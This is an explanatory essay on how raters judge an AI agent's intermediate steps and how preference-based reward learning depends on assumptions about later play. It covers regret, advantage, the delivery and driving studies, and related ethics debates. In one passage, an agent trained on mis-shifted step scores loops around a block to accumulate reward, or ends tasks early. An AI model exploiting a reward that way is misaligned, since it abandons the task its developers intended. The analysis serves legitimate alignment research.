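# Judging an agent's intermediate actions when their value depends on its later choices

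## Why the value of a step depends on who acts next

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as reading files, editing code and running tests until a program works. Step-level evaluation means judging individual actions, either instead of the finished result or alongside it. The rater, a person or another AI model, scores one action or picks the better of two. Developers collect these ratings because the finished result comes late and provides little detail. If an agent fails after two hundred actions, a single bad score for the result doesn't show where the attempt went wrong.

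Most steps have little value of their own. Rewriting a module from scratch is a good move for a programmer who will finish the rewrite, but a bad one for a programmer who will abandon it halfway. A rater who scores the rewrite as it begins has to assume something about what the programmer will do next, and usually does so without noticing. People make the same kind of assumption when they compare short clips of a robot's behaviour, mark a mathematical solution line by line, or read the log of an agent's work. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, has terms for stating the problem exactly.

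### States, policies and values

A state is the situation in which the agent has to choose an action. For a coding agent, it is the contents of the files plus whatever the agent has read and written so far. An action is what the agent does in a state. Each action leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance, and brings a reward, a number measuring success. In many tasks every reward is zero until the end. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt, and a prefix is the part of it up to and including the action being judged. A policy (π) is the rule that gives the probability of the agent taking each action in each state. In current systems it is usually a trained model.

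The state value V is the total reward to expect from a state onward if π makes every choice. The action value Q is the total reward to expect after one particular action, with π making every choice after that. The advantage A is the action value minus the state value, so it measures how much the action changes the agent's prospects. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, define the values in essentially this form:

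$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_0 + r_1 + r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s \,\right]$$

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,a,s') + V^{\pi}(s') \,\right]$$

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here *s* is the state, *a* the action, *s'* the next state and *r* the reward. E is the average over everything that chance and the policy might do. Many textbooks also multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below one, which makes distant rewards count for less, but the argument is the same without it.

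For a rater, the important part of these formulas is the superscript π. The formula for Q fixes the action *a*, whatever π would have done in that state, and leaves every later choice to π, which acts as the continuation policy. The same action in the same state can have a different value under a different continuation policy, so an action value is incomplete without one.

An optimal policy, π\*, has a value at least as high as any other policy's in every state, and we write its value functions and advantage as V\*, Q\* and A\*. A\* is never above zero, because no action can improve on optimal play, and the best actions have an advantage of exactly zero. For an ordinary policy, the advantages average to zero over the actions the policy itself takes, so usually some of those actions have positive advantages and others have negative ones.

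### Working backwards from the last choice

The standard method for computing such values is backward induction, which works from the last choice to the first. For each state in which only one choice remains, it compares the outcomes of the available actions and settles that choice. It assigns the resulting value to the state, as if the state were itself a final outcome. It then uses these values to compare the actions at the choice before, and repeats the process until it reaches the first choice. Chess programmers use backward induction to build tables of solved endgames.

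"Settling" a choice can mean two different things, and the formulas differ accordingly:

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,a,s') + V^{*}(s') \,\right]$$

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,a,s') + V^{\pi}(s') \,\right]$$

The maximum gives a step's value if the agent makes the best available choice at every later step, while the weighted sum gives its value if the agent follows π, mistakes included. To calculate the first, a rater must know the best later actions, and to calculate the second, the agent's probabilities. Raters seldom know either. Two options at each of thirty steps already make more than a billion paths, and an agent that writes text has far more than two options at each step. Raters therefore guess. If the budget allows, developers can instead use rollouts, in which they repeatedly run a policy from the given state to the end and average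 the results.

### A safe action and a risky one

A task with two choices is enough to show what is at stake. The safe action ends the task at once with a reward of 0. The risky action leads to a follow-up choice, which brings +1 if the agent makes it well and −1 if the agent makes it badly. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, a paper on training AI systems from human preferences, use a small problem of this shape, which they adapted from earlier work by Knox. If the agent chooses well with probability *p*, the value of the risky action is

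$$Q^{\pi}(\text{risky}) = p \cdot (+1) + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p - 1.$$

Under perfect play, the follow-up choice always goes well, so the risky action is worth +1 and the safe one 0. If the agent's follow-up choice goes well only with probability *p* = 0.3, the risky action is worth −0.4 on average, and the safe action is better. A single run yields either +1 or −1, so it can't show this average.

| What the rater assumes | Value of the risky action, *p* = 0.3 | Value of the risky action, *p* = 0.8 |
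|---|---|---|
| The best possible follow-up | +1 | +1 |
| The agent's usual follow-up | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| The one run that happened | +1 in 30% of runs, −1 in 70% | +1 in 80% of runs, −1 in 20% |

The conflict is sharper when actions are compared by their advantages. Suppose the agent with *p* = 0.3 takes the safe and the risky action equally often. The starting state then has a value of −0.2, the risky action has an advantage of −0.2, and the safe action has an advantage of +0.2. Under perfect play, the risky action has an advantage of 0 and the safe action has an advantage of −1. Two raters who agree on every fact of the task and compute correctly would therefore rank the actions in opposite orders if one assumed this agent's play and the other assumed perfect play.

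The break-even point is *p* = 0.5. According to Dandekar and colleagues, a preference for the risky action becomes harmful once the agent picks the losing follow-up more than half the time. They give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer road well away from it. The cliff road is better for a driver who can stay on it to the end, but a rater who prefers it for that reason may be training a car that will drive off the edge.

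The break-even point depends on the stakes. If a good follow-up brings a gain of *W* and a bad one a loss of *L*, the risky action is better only when the probability *p* of a good follow-up exceeds *L*/(*W* + *L*). With a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, the agent has to choose well more than nine times in ten, but if those values are swapped, it only has to do so more than one time in ten.

The value of a risky action also depends on how many choices follow it. Suppose ten choices follow instead of one, and a single mistake spoils the result. An agent that gets each choice right 90% of the time gets all ten right about 35% of the time, so the risky action is worth roughly −0.3, compared with +0.8 when only one choice follows. To break even over ten choices, the agent needs to get each one right about 93% of the time. Agents that notice and repair their mistakes do better than this, but in long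 tasks the gap between perfect play and usual play can be wide even for a competent agent.

### Ratings that go out of date

Developers often use ratings to train the agent, and training changes *p*. Suppose a rater correctly marks the risky action as the worse one for an agent with *p* = 0.3. The developer then trains the agent on ratings of both choices, the agent gets better at the follow-up, and *p* rises to 0.8. The risky action is now worth +0.6, which makes it the better one, so the old rating is wrong for the trained agent.

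The outcome is worse if the agent learns quickly from the mark on its first choice. It then stops taking the risky action, so it never reaches the follow-up choice and gets no practice at it. As a result, *p* stays at 0.3, the mark stays correct, and the agent gets 0 instead of the +0.6 it could have reached.

One remedy is to train the last choice first. The developer starts the agent in the state that follows the risky action, trains it there until *p* stops rising, and only then collects ratings of the first choice. This is backward induction applied to the order of training. The developer must be able to place the agent directly in late states, which is easy in a simulator but hard in, say, a live customer account. Later training on the first choice must also not damage the skill the agent has just learned. Alternatively, the developer can collect new ratings after each round of training,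 provided the agent still reaches the follow-up choice often enough to improve at it.

Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal that such schedules approximate. For any fixed set of comparisons, some labelling leads to the best policy that training on that set can produce. The ideal rater holds beliefs about the agent that generate those labels. They offer this as a theoretical reference point and do not propose to compute it. They say the ideal rater should assume perfect play when there are infinitely many comparisons without noise and the model can represent any policy. With finite data, noisy labels or a limited model, perfect play may be the wrong assumption. Real projects always face at least one of these limits, though how far this changes the right label will vary a good deal from task to task.

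### Optimal, expected and observed continuation

The rows of the table correspond to three assumptions about what follows a step.

Under the optimal continuation, the rater values a step as if every later choice will be the best available. This value, Q\*, is never lower than the value under the agent's own policy, so any error in using it to estimate that value is an overestimate, which more raters or more ratings won't cancel. It overrates steps whose payoff depends on difficult work later on. Its advantage is that it depends only on the task, so a correct rating stays correct however the agent changes. Learning algorithms differ in the same way. Q-learning values an action by the best next action, while SARSA uses the next action the agent takes. According to the summary of Packt's *Optimal versus safe paths*, Q-learning takes the optimal route to a goal and SARSA takes a safer one.

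Under the expected continuation, the rater assumes that the agent will go on as it usually does, averaged over its possible runs. The resulting rating is the action value under the agent's own policy, which is the right forecast if nothing else changes. However, the rater has to know how the agent usually behaves, and the rating becomes outdated as the agent learns. Outside influences can also change what raters believe about an agent, as Dandekar and colleagues confirmed in an experiment with human raters.

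Under the observed continuation, the rater judges the step by the one run that followed it. That run's total reward equals the step's expected value on average, but it varies from run to run. With *p* = 0.3, a rater who goes by one run will wrongly prefer the risky action 30% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of three runs lowers the error only to about 22%, while taking it over twenty-five runs lowers it to below 2%. Knox and colleagues give the example of buying a lottery ticket, a poor decision that can look good after a lucky outcome.

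A foresight judgement has to rest on a forecast because the rater sees only the prefix. In a hindsight judgement, the rater has seen what followed and can use the observed run instead of a forecast, but doesn't have to. A rater who has seen a lottery ticket win can still call buying it a bad decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either standard and that instructions or the rating interface can influence which one they use. Hindsight is legitimately useful when the run reveals a fault that was already present in the step, such as deleting a file that a later test needed, because the rater then learns about the step itself and not only about luck.

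### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have debated the same problem since the 1970s. In a case from Holly Goldman (1978), which Jackson and Pargetter discuss in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986), Professor Procrastinate is asked to review a student's paper before a job talk. If he accepts and writes the review, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If he declines, someone else gives mediocre comments and the student gets a second-rate offer. If he accepts and writes nothing, the student gets no offer. He could write the review, but if he accepted he would not. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, say he ought to decline, because what would happen if he declined is better than what would happen if he accepted. Possibilists say he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best series of acts he can perform. They reason like a rater who assumes the optimal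 continuation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) sets out the main objections. Against possibilism, a professor who acts on his supposed duty to accept brings about the worst outcome, and the verdict stays the same however terrible that outcome is. Against actualism, he escapes a duty he is able to fulfil merely because he is disposed to behave badly. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Probabilism*, weight later choices like the professor's by their probability, which is the ethical counterpart of the expected continuation and makes the answer depend on the stakes as well as the odds. One actualist defence also fails once probability is involved. Jackson and Pargetter point out that if the professor did accept and write the review, it would be false that he would not write it, so he would have broken no duty to decline. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist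 Obligations* (2009), a blog essay, replies that this does not work when he is only very likely not to write, because that was still very likely even if he then writes the review.

### What the rating is for

Developers commonly use step ratings for four purposes, which are training, choosing among candidates, stopping an agent and assigning blame. These purposes call for different continuation policies, and a rating collected for one can mislead a developer who reuses it for another.

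A rater whose marks will train the agent is like a friend advising Procrastinate. The friend can influence whether he accepts but not whether he writes. Dandekar and colleagues note that an agent's later decisions may not look like a risk from the agent's side, because the agent controls them, but they are a risk to a rater who can influence only the present step. For training, the value of a step therefore depends on how the policy that exists afterwards would continue from it, which the rater has to guess. The current policy is the natural starting point for that guess because it can be run and measured, though a theorem on advantages gives reasons for sometimes letting a different policy finish the work.

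Choosing among candidates is simpler because the agent isn't trained further before it continues. A system generates several possible next steps, the rater picks one, and the same agent carries on. With *p* = 0.3, the rater should pick the safe action, unless the developer can return to the follow-up choice, try it ten times and keep the best result. At least one of ten independent attempts succeeds about 97% of the time, so the risky action is then worth about +0.94, ignoring the resources the attempts use. The rating should then describe the agent together with the filter that selects the result. This value also depends on the filter recognising a success, which is easy for a program with a full set of tests and much harder for an essay.

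A monitor that decides whether to stop an agent has to compare letting the agent continue with whatever would happen after a stop. Suppose the agent with *p* = 0.3 has already taken the risky action. Letting it continue is worth −0.4. If a person who chooses well nine times in ten can take over, stopping is worth +0.8, minus the value of that person's time. Assuming optimal continuation is dangerous here because it values letting the agent continue at +1. Any state from which a perfect agent could still recover would look acceptable, so the monitor would intervene only after recovery had become impossible. If the person always takes over at the follow-up choice, the rating of the earlier step also changes, and the risky action counts as a good one for this agent.

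Blame is the hardest of the four to assign. Suppose the agent takes the risky action, chooses badly afterward and ends with −1. If we assume perfect play after the risky action, that action did no harm and the bad follow-up caused the whole loss. If we assume the agent's usual play, the risky action had already lowered the expected outcome from the safe 0 to −0.4, and the follow-up accounts for the remaining 0.6. The first account can help an engineer decide which skill to improve, but judging whether this agent should have taken the risk at all requires the second.

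If we assign blame for a step according to what the agent was expected to do next, predictable failure becomes an excuse. Timmerman and Swenson (2019), in *How to Be an Actualist and Blame People*, describe Gabi, who has 500 dollars and knows that if she keeps it until tomorrow, she will spend it on a tablet when she could save three lives. She buys the tablet today to avoid doing wrong tomorrow. Standard actualism permits this, and if people are blameless whenever they do what is permitted for the right reasons, Gabi is blameless. Timmerman and Swenson reject that conclusion as plainly wrong and argue that actualists can repair their view. If there are settled facts about what people would freely do, Cohen and Timmerman favour a different response, which is to keep two kinds of "ought", one that fits the possibilist's intuitions and one that fits the actualist's. A team reviewing a failed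 run can similarly record two figures for each step, one for what a perfect agent could have achieved from there and one for what this agent was likely to achieve.

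## What people assume when they compare two unfinished clips of behaviour

Developers who cannot write down a reward function often learn one from comparisons. A rater watches two short clips of an agent at work and picks the better one. After many such choices, a program searches for the reward function that best explains them, and the agent trains on that function. The clips usually end before the task does, for example while a car is still moving or a game is still undecided. The program needs a formula for how raters choose. If raters consider what will happen after the clip and the formula leaves this out, the program will attribute the effect of their forecasts to something else.

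### Partial return and regret

In the usual set-up each clip σ has a score, and the probability that a rater prefers clip 1 depends on its lead over clip 2:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(\sigma_1)-\text{score}(\sigma_2))}}$$

With equal scores, the rater picks each clip half the time. With a lead of 1, the rater picks the higher-scoring clip 73% of the time, and with a lead of 2, 88% of the time. Researchers disagree about what the score should be. Most use the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards inside the clip. Knox and colleagues proposed regret, which measures how far the actions in the clip fall short of optimal play. For a clip with *T* actions,

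$$\text{partial return}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t$$

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[V^{*}(s_t) - Q^{*}(s_t,a_t)\right] = -\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A^{*}(s_t,a_t)$$

Lower regret is better, so the score is the sum of the optimal advantages. If actions have no random effects, the values of the states in the middle of the clip cancel out:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^{*}(s_0) - \left(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^{*}(s_T)\right)$$

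A clip's regret is the reward a perfect agent could have earned from the start of the clip, minus the sum of what the agent earned during the clip and what a perfect agent could still earn from the clip's end.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. The first clip shows the car heading for the wall and ends just before the crash. In the second, the car starts on course for a crash but escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it contains no penalty. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a crash and 1 for a scrape, and that by the end of the first clip it is too late to brake. The first clip then has a regret of 100, because the car could still have avoided the wall when the clip began. The second has a regret of 0, because a scrape was the best outcome the car could still achieve.

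The result depends on where the clip stops. If the crash clip ended a second earlier, while a perfect driver could still brake without losing any reward, its regret would be 0 as well. A rater who has watched this car hit walls before would probably disagree with that score. The regret formula uses V\* and Q\*, so it describes a rater who assumes the car will drive optimally after the clip ends.

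Partial return and regret also treat luck differently. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, so it is worth +0.5 on average. A rater who always picks the higher partial return prefers a winning clip to a safe one and a safe clip to a losing one. If the win drops to 9, the risky action is worth −0.5, but this rater's choices stay the same, so a program could not learn from any number of them whether to take the risk. A rater who goes by regret prefers either risky clip to the safe one, even the losing clip, when the win is 11, and prefers the safe clip when the win is 9. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons by regret always identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, while unlimited comparisons by partial return sometimes do not.

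### How 50 people compared clips of a delivery van

To find out which score describes people's preferences better, Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Each move of the van costs 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin earns 1 and a roadblock costs 1. The game ends when the van reaches its destination, which earns 50, or hits a sheep, which costs 50. Participants learned these amounts as sums of money, played several rounds and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. Of 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 who did badly on a comprehension test and 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep. That left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons.

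The researchers measured each formula's predictions by cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a formula gives a higher probability to the choices people made. Guessing at random scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the answer a person gave. Regret describes the choices better, but neither formula predicts single choices well. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because participants could answer that two clips were equally good, and no formula can score below 0.69 on those answers.

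The state at the end of the clip affected people's preferences separately from the rewards. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip that had improved the van's prospects more, with rank correlations of about 0.3.

Knox and colleagues then used the human choices to learn reward functions. Both formulas led to near-optimal driving with about 180 comparisons or more, but the regret formula did so more often with roughly 20 to 90. These results include a second batch of comparisons that the researchers collected solely to help the partial return formula. Without that batch, that formula led to policies worse than random driving.

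The experiment shows that people consider where a clip leaves the agent, but it can't show what kind of play they expect after that. The main batch of clips came from all possible three-move paths rather than from one agent's runs, so raters had no consistent behaviour from which to predict the van's later moves. Raters who assumed perfect play would also have answered most questions the same way as those who assumed merely sensible play.

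### Mistaking a forecast for a reward

Most programs that learn from comparisons still assume that raters choose by partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that if raters choose by regret instead, such a program learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, not the reward. An advantage already includes the future consequences of an action, but the program treats it as an immediate reward and the agent adds it up over all its future steps, which seems to count the future twice.

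Using the optimal advantage as the reward does no harm in the ideal case. No action has an optimal advantage above 0, so no run can total more than 0, and an agent reaches 0 by taking the best action every time. The future gets counted a second time, but this adds nothing under the best play. The optimal policies are therefore the same as under the true reward, and the agent learns them faster because each step's score immediately shows whether the action was good.

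An agent can behave badly when the best actions do not score exactly 0. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot show whether they do, because adding the same constant to every step's score leaves the differences between clips unchanged. Suppose the best actions score +0.1. An agent that drives around a block of four squares gains 0.4 per lap, so it can collect more by circling forever than by making the delivery. If the best actions score −0.1, the agent loses 0.4 per lap and will try to end the task even when it should keep going.

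Knox and colleagues tested this account in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grid tasks, with simulated raters who chose by regret. They compared agents that used the learned scores as rewards with agents that took the highest-scoring action in each state. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of these the difference was in the direction expected from the loops. The error is therefore usually harmless, but when it matters it can change whether the agent finishes.

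One remedy is to include clips that continue past the end of the task, where nothing more happens and every step earns 0. This moved the best scores closer to 0, but not all the way. A simpler remedy is to pick the action with the highest score in each state without adding the scores up. A developer who totals step ratings over a long agent run faces the same problem, because if every sensible step gets a positive rating, an agent can raise its total by taking more steps.

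The 2023 paper also reinterprets how developers trained ChatGPT and similar chatbots. Raters compared single replies, and developers trained the model to maximise the score of each reply as if the conversation ended there. If the scores were rewards, this training would ignore each reply's effect on later turns. If raters judged replies by regret, the scores are advantages, which already account for later turns, so choosing the highest-scoring reply each time is correct. The code is the same under both readings. The paper does not test which one fits the chatbots' raters, and the regret reading requires raters to be able to judge how a conversation would go under optimal replies.

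### Separating what raters want from what they expect

Raters can also be wrong about the environment. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows it taking one step off the left edge of a grid, and the other shows it taking two steps towards the treasure. A rater who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that the robot will reappear on the right beside the treasure, prefers the step to the left. A program that uses the regret formula with the real grid cannot explain this choice by the treasure alone, so it infers that the rater wants the robot to be at the left edge.

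Their alternative score is the bootstrapped return, which adds the rater's own estimate of the end state to the rewards in the clip:

$$\text{score}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

Here *V* is what the rater expects to follow, whether or not that expectation is accurate. The program fits *r* and *V* jointly. In the treasure example, the mistaken belief appears in *V* as a high value for the left edge, while *r* still rewards only the treasure.

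Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two conditions. First, some reward function must capture the rater's preferences over complete futures. Second, the rater must compare clips by imagining the same policy and the same environment continuing after each one, and the long-run behaviour they imagine must not depend on where the clip ended. If both conditions hold and a pair of *r* and *V* reproduces all the rater's choices, then *r* ranks complete futures as the rater does. The imagined policy can be perfect, typical or unrealistic, and the developer doesn't have to know which.

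A test of the method used two simulated raters who wanted a robot to reach one corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed the robot could pass through walls and come out on the other side. The program recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is more than eight times as many as the 50 delivery raters supplied, even though this grid is a quarter of the size. Learning was slower when the raters' expectations influenced their choices more. It was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because *V* then cancels out.

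The bootstrapped return also covers raters who look only at the rewards in the clip, which is the case where *V* is 0 everywhere. It does not help with raters who judge by advantage but hold false beliefs about the environment. Marklund and Van Roy show that partial return, advantage and bootstrapped return can all lead to the wrong goals with such raters. If the regret model describes people correctly, these raters may be common.

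A clip from the middle of a chess game, or of a coding task rewarded only when the program works, contains no reward. A rater's comparison of two such clips therefore reflects what the rater expects to happen later. Only clips that reach the end reveal the rater's goal. This is a further difficulty for step-level evaluation, because a developer who wants to know whether a step was good needs the rater's expectation, and separating it from the goal does not make it more accurate.

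### Judging an agent by how it has been behaving

The idea that raters respond to the particular agent they are watching is older than this debate. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) explains that TAMER, an early method for training agents from live human feedback, instead treats feedback as the value of an action under a fixed, ideal policy. Under that assumption, an action should receive the same praise however the agent has behaved before.

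In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed that people's feedback on an action depends on how the agent behaved earlier. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Participants rated each move on a slider from −50, a mild electric shock, to +50, praise and treats. In the first two of three rounds, the dog behaved badly by crossing the green squares, passably by taking a detour, or well by taking the shortest permitted route. In the last round, every dog took the detour. The same opening move received an average of +9.8 when the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 when it had already been taking the detour, and −10.8 when it had been taking the best route.

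MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the advantage under the agent's current policy, A^π. On this account, praise for an action fades as the agent adopts it, because the action is no longer an improvement. A trainer would also praise a mediocre action from a bad agent but criticise it from a good one. Their training method, COACH (convergent actor-critic by humans), updates the policy using the trainer's feedback in place of a calculated advantage. They used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the method to deep neural networks.

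The dog experiment is better evidence about what raters compared the dog's behaviour to than about what they expected it to do next. Since A^π is Q^π minus V^π, a change in V^π, the dog's usual performance, is enough to turn praise into criticism even if raters expect the same moves to follow. The advantage account is also incomplete, because it implies that a dog that always takes the detour should get feedback near zero for taking it again, yet participants clearly punished it. They seem to have judged the dog partly by whether it improved and partly by a fixed idea of the right route.

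Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, build the forecast itself into a model of how people compare clips. SP3O is a method for training a policy directly from comparisons of clips, without first learning a reward function. The assumed rater adds up the rewards in the clip and then estimates how the policy on show would carry on from the last action:

$$\text{score}(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{k-1} r(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^{L-1}\left[Q^{\pi}(s_L,a_L) + \xi\right]$$

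*L* is the length of the clip, γ is the discount factor, π is the policy that produced the clip and ξ is the rater's error, which is at most ν. Assmus and colleagues argue that this expected continuation is easier for people to judge than regret, because a rater may not know what optimal play looks like but can watch an agent and extrapolate.

The model leads to a rule about how long clips should be. If raters can view *N* steps in total, then with probability 1 − δ the error in estimating the policy's value is at most

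$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\,\log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

Longer clips mean fewer clips, so the square-root term grows. They also push the rater's forecast further into the future, where it counts for less. With γ = 0.99, going from 5 to 50 steps per clip cuts the weight of the forecast error from 0.96 to 0.61 but roughly triples the square-root term. In simulations with a running robot, the best clip length increased with the number of steps raters could view, consistent with the formula.

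In the three simulated robot tasks, SP3O with at least one of its clip lengths beat the methods that compare whole runs when the tasks were longest. However, Assmus and colleagues simulated the raters, and as the forecast they used the rewards from the rest of the actual run, whereas their theory uses the expected continuation. In a second test, on making a language model less toxic, a classifier scored each sentence alone, without a forecast. The work does not test whether people can extrapolate from a clip as the theory requires.

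### Teaching raters which question to answer

If raters' choices do not match the assumptions built into a program, a developer can change the program or try to change how the raters choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change the raters, again mostly with the delivery game. They showed raters each clip's partial return or regret, trained them to calculate one of the two, or changed only the wording of the question. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had better immediate outcomes to encourage choices based on partial return, and which path reflected better decision-making to encourage choices based on regret.

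Two follow-up experiments made the conditions harder. In one, people trained on the delivery game and then rated clips from a different game with a spaceship. The other added tunnels that moved the van to a random place. This randomness means a good decision can have a bad result, so regret differs from the change in expected return. The change in expected return is the sum of the rewards in the clip plus the value of its last state minus the value of its first. To encourage people to use this measure, the researchers asked them which path they would prefer to start with.

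| What the researchers changed | Intended basis for choices | Raters (changed / control) | Shift in choices | Learned reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score shown on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Score shown on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
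| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | None | Better |
| Question wording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Better |
| Question wording | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slight, not significant | Better |
| Question wording, game with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Slight, not significant | Better |
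| Question wording, game with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | Slight, not significant | Mixed |

Showing people the score works, but it requires the true reward function, which developers normally don't have. Training people is the strongest practical method, but it can backfire. People trained to judge by partial return did so faithfully, and the program then learned worse reward functions from their choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' explanation is that partial return can leave the right policy undetermined. Training people to judge by regret did not carry over to the spaceship game, and those participants reported more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained raters' choices already fitted regret more closely than trained raters' choices fitted partial return.

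Changing the question is easy, but the effect is hard to control. In the tunnel game, asking people which path they would prefer to start with moved their choices significantly towards regret, which was not the aim. With nine or ten people per group, the experiments could easily miss modest effects.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately collect ratings of both outcomes and decisions, because the two together contain more information than either alone. However, regret is defined relative to the best possible play, and none of the experiments varied what raters believed about the agent's own ability, the belief central to Dandekar and colleagues' preference model.

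## A driving study that changed what raters believed about the agent

The regret formula values every clip as if perfect play will follow it, whatever the rater thinks of the agent. Dandekar and colleagues replace perfect play with the policy the rater imagines. If we write that policy as π_B, a clip's score is

$$\text{score}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A^{\pi_B}(s_t,a_t)$$

If the rater imagines a perfect agent, π_B is π\* and the formula reduces to the regret model. If the rater expects the agent to keep acting exactly as it does now, π_B is the agent's current policy, and the advantages are those that MacGlashan and colleagues used to describe feedback on the virtual dog. Most raters probably expect something else. Someone who has never seen a self-driving car may expect it to drive like a person, in which case π_B doesn't match the policy of any agent the developer has.

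As with regret, the values in the middle of the clip cancel out when nothing in the environment is random:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A^{\pi_B}(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^{\pi_B}(s_T) - V^{\pi_B}(s_0)$$

If both clips start in the same state, the last term is the same for both and cancels. The rater then adds the reward in the clip to the reward the imagined agent would get afterwards. This sum is Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return, except that the forecast now depends on which agent the rater imagines.

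Suppose two clips start where a cliff road and an inland road divide, and each clip follows one of the roads. The cliff road saves 15 minutes, a crash is as bad as losing 100 minutes, and both clips end before anything has gone wrong. The rater should prefer the cliff clip if the car has less than a 15% chance of crashing on the rest of the road. Two raters who put that chance at 5% and 25% will choose different clips, although they want the same thing and saw the same footage. A program that models both raters as expecting perfect driving can explain their disagreement only by treating one of them as caring less about time or answering at random.

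The forecast can also be tied to a real agent. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) score an action by Q^π minus V\*, where π is the policy that produced the clip. They address a problem that arises when developers pool clips from many versions of an agent. In their example, a weak policy does better from one state and the optimal policy does better from another. If a program treats all the clips as optimal play, these results look contradictory and are attributed to chance in the environment, which can lead the program to favour the wrong state. Cho and colleagues therefore store the policy with each clip, which improved learning in simulated robot-arm tasks. However, the stored policy is available only to the program, so if the rater has never watched that agent, π_B may still be far from π.

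### The ideal belief and its bound

Dandekar and colleagues measure raters against the ideal rater, whose labels lead to the best policy that training on a given set of comparisons can produce. They call the mismatch between a rater's beliefs and the ideal ones agent-labeler disagreement. If δ is the largest such disagreement, their theorem limits the loss from training on the rater's labels instead of the ideal ones:

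$$V^{\pi_{\text{best}}} - V^{\pi_{\text{rater}}} \le \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

Here π_best is that best policy and π_rater is the policy that results from the rater's labels. The theorem assumes noiseless labels, a deterministic setting and a tabular agent, which stores a separate choice for every state. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 100δ, so a δ of 0.01 limits the loss to 1. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100 in total, so the bound guarantees nothing when δ is 1.

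The proof uses the performance difference lemma, which expresses the gap between two policies through the advantages of one of them. The derivation in the lecture note *Performance Difference Lemma* compares the policies on the first action, then applies the same comparison to the state that follows, and so on without end. Applied to the two trained policies, the lemma gives

$$V^{\pi_{\text{best}}}(s_0) - V^{\pi_{\text{rater}}}(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi_{\text{best}}}(s) - Q^{\pi_{\text{best}}}(s,\pi_{\text{rater}}(s))\right]$$

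The average is over the states that π_rater visits, with later visits weighted less. The bracket is the value lost when the rater's policy chooses one action and the best policy chooses all later ones. If this value is never more than δ, the total loss is at most δ/(1−γ).

That last step has a gap, because the lemma measures how much value an action loses using the values of the best trained policy, π_best, while δ is measured with the ideal belief. These measurements agree if the ideal belief equals the value function of π_best, but Dandekar and colleagues say they do not derive the ideal belief from that function. They define it by the labels it produces, and noiseless labels show only which action is better, not by how much.

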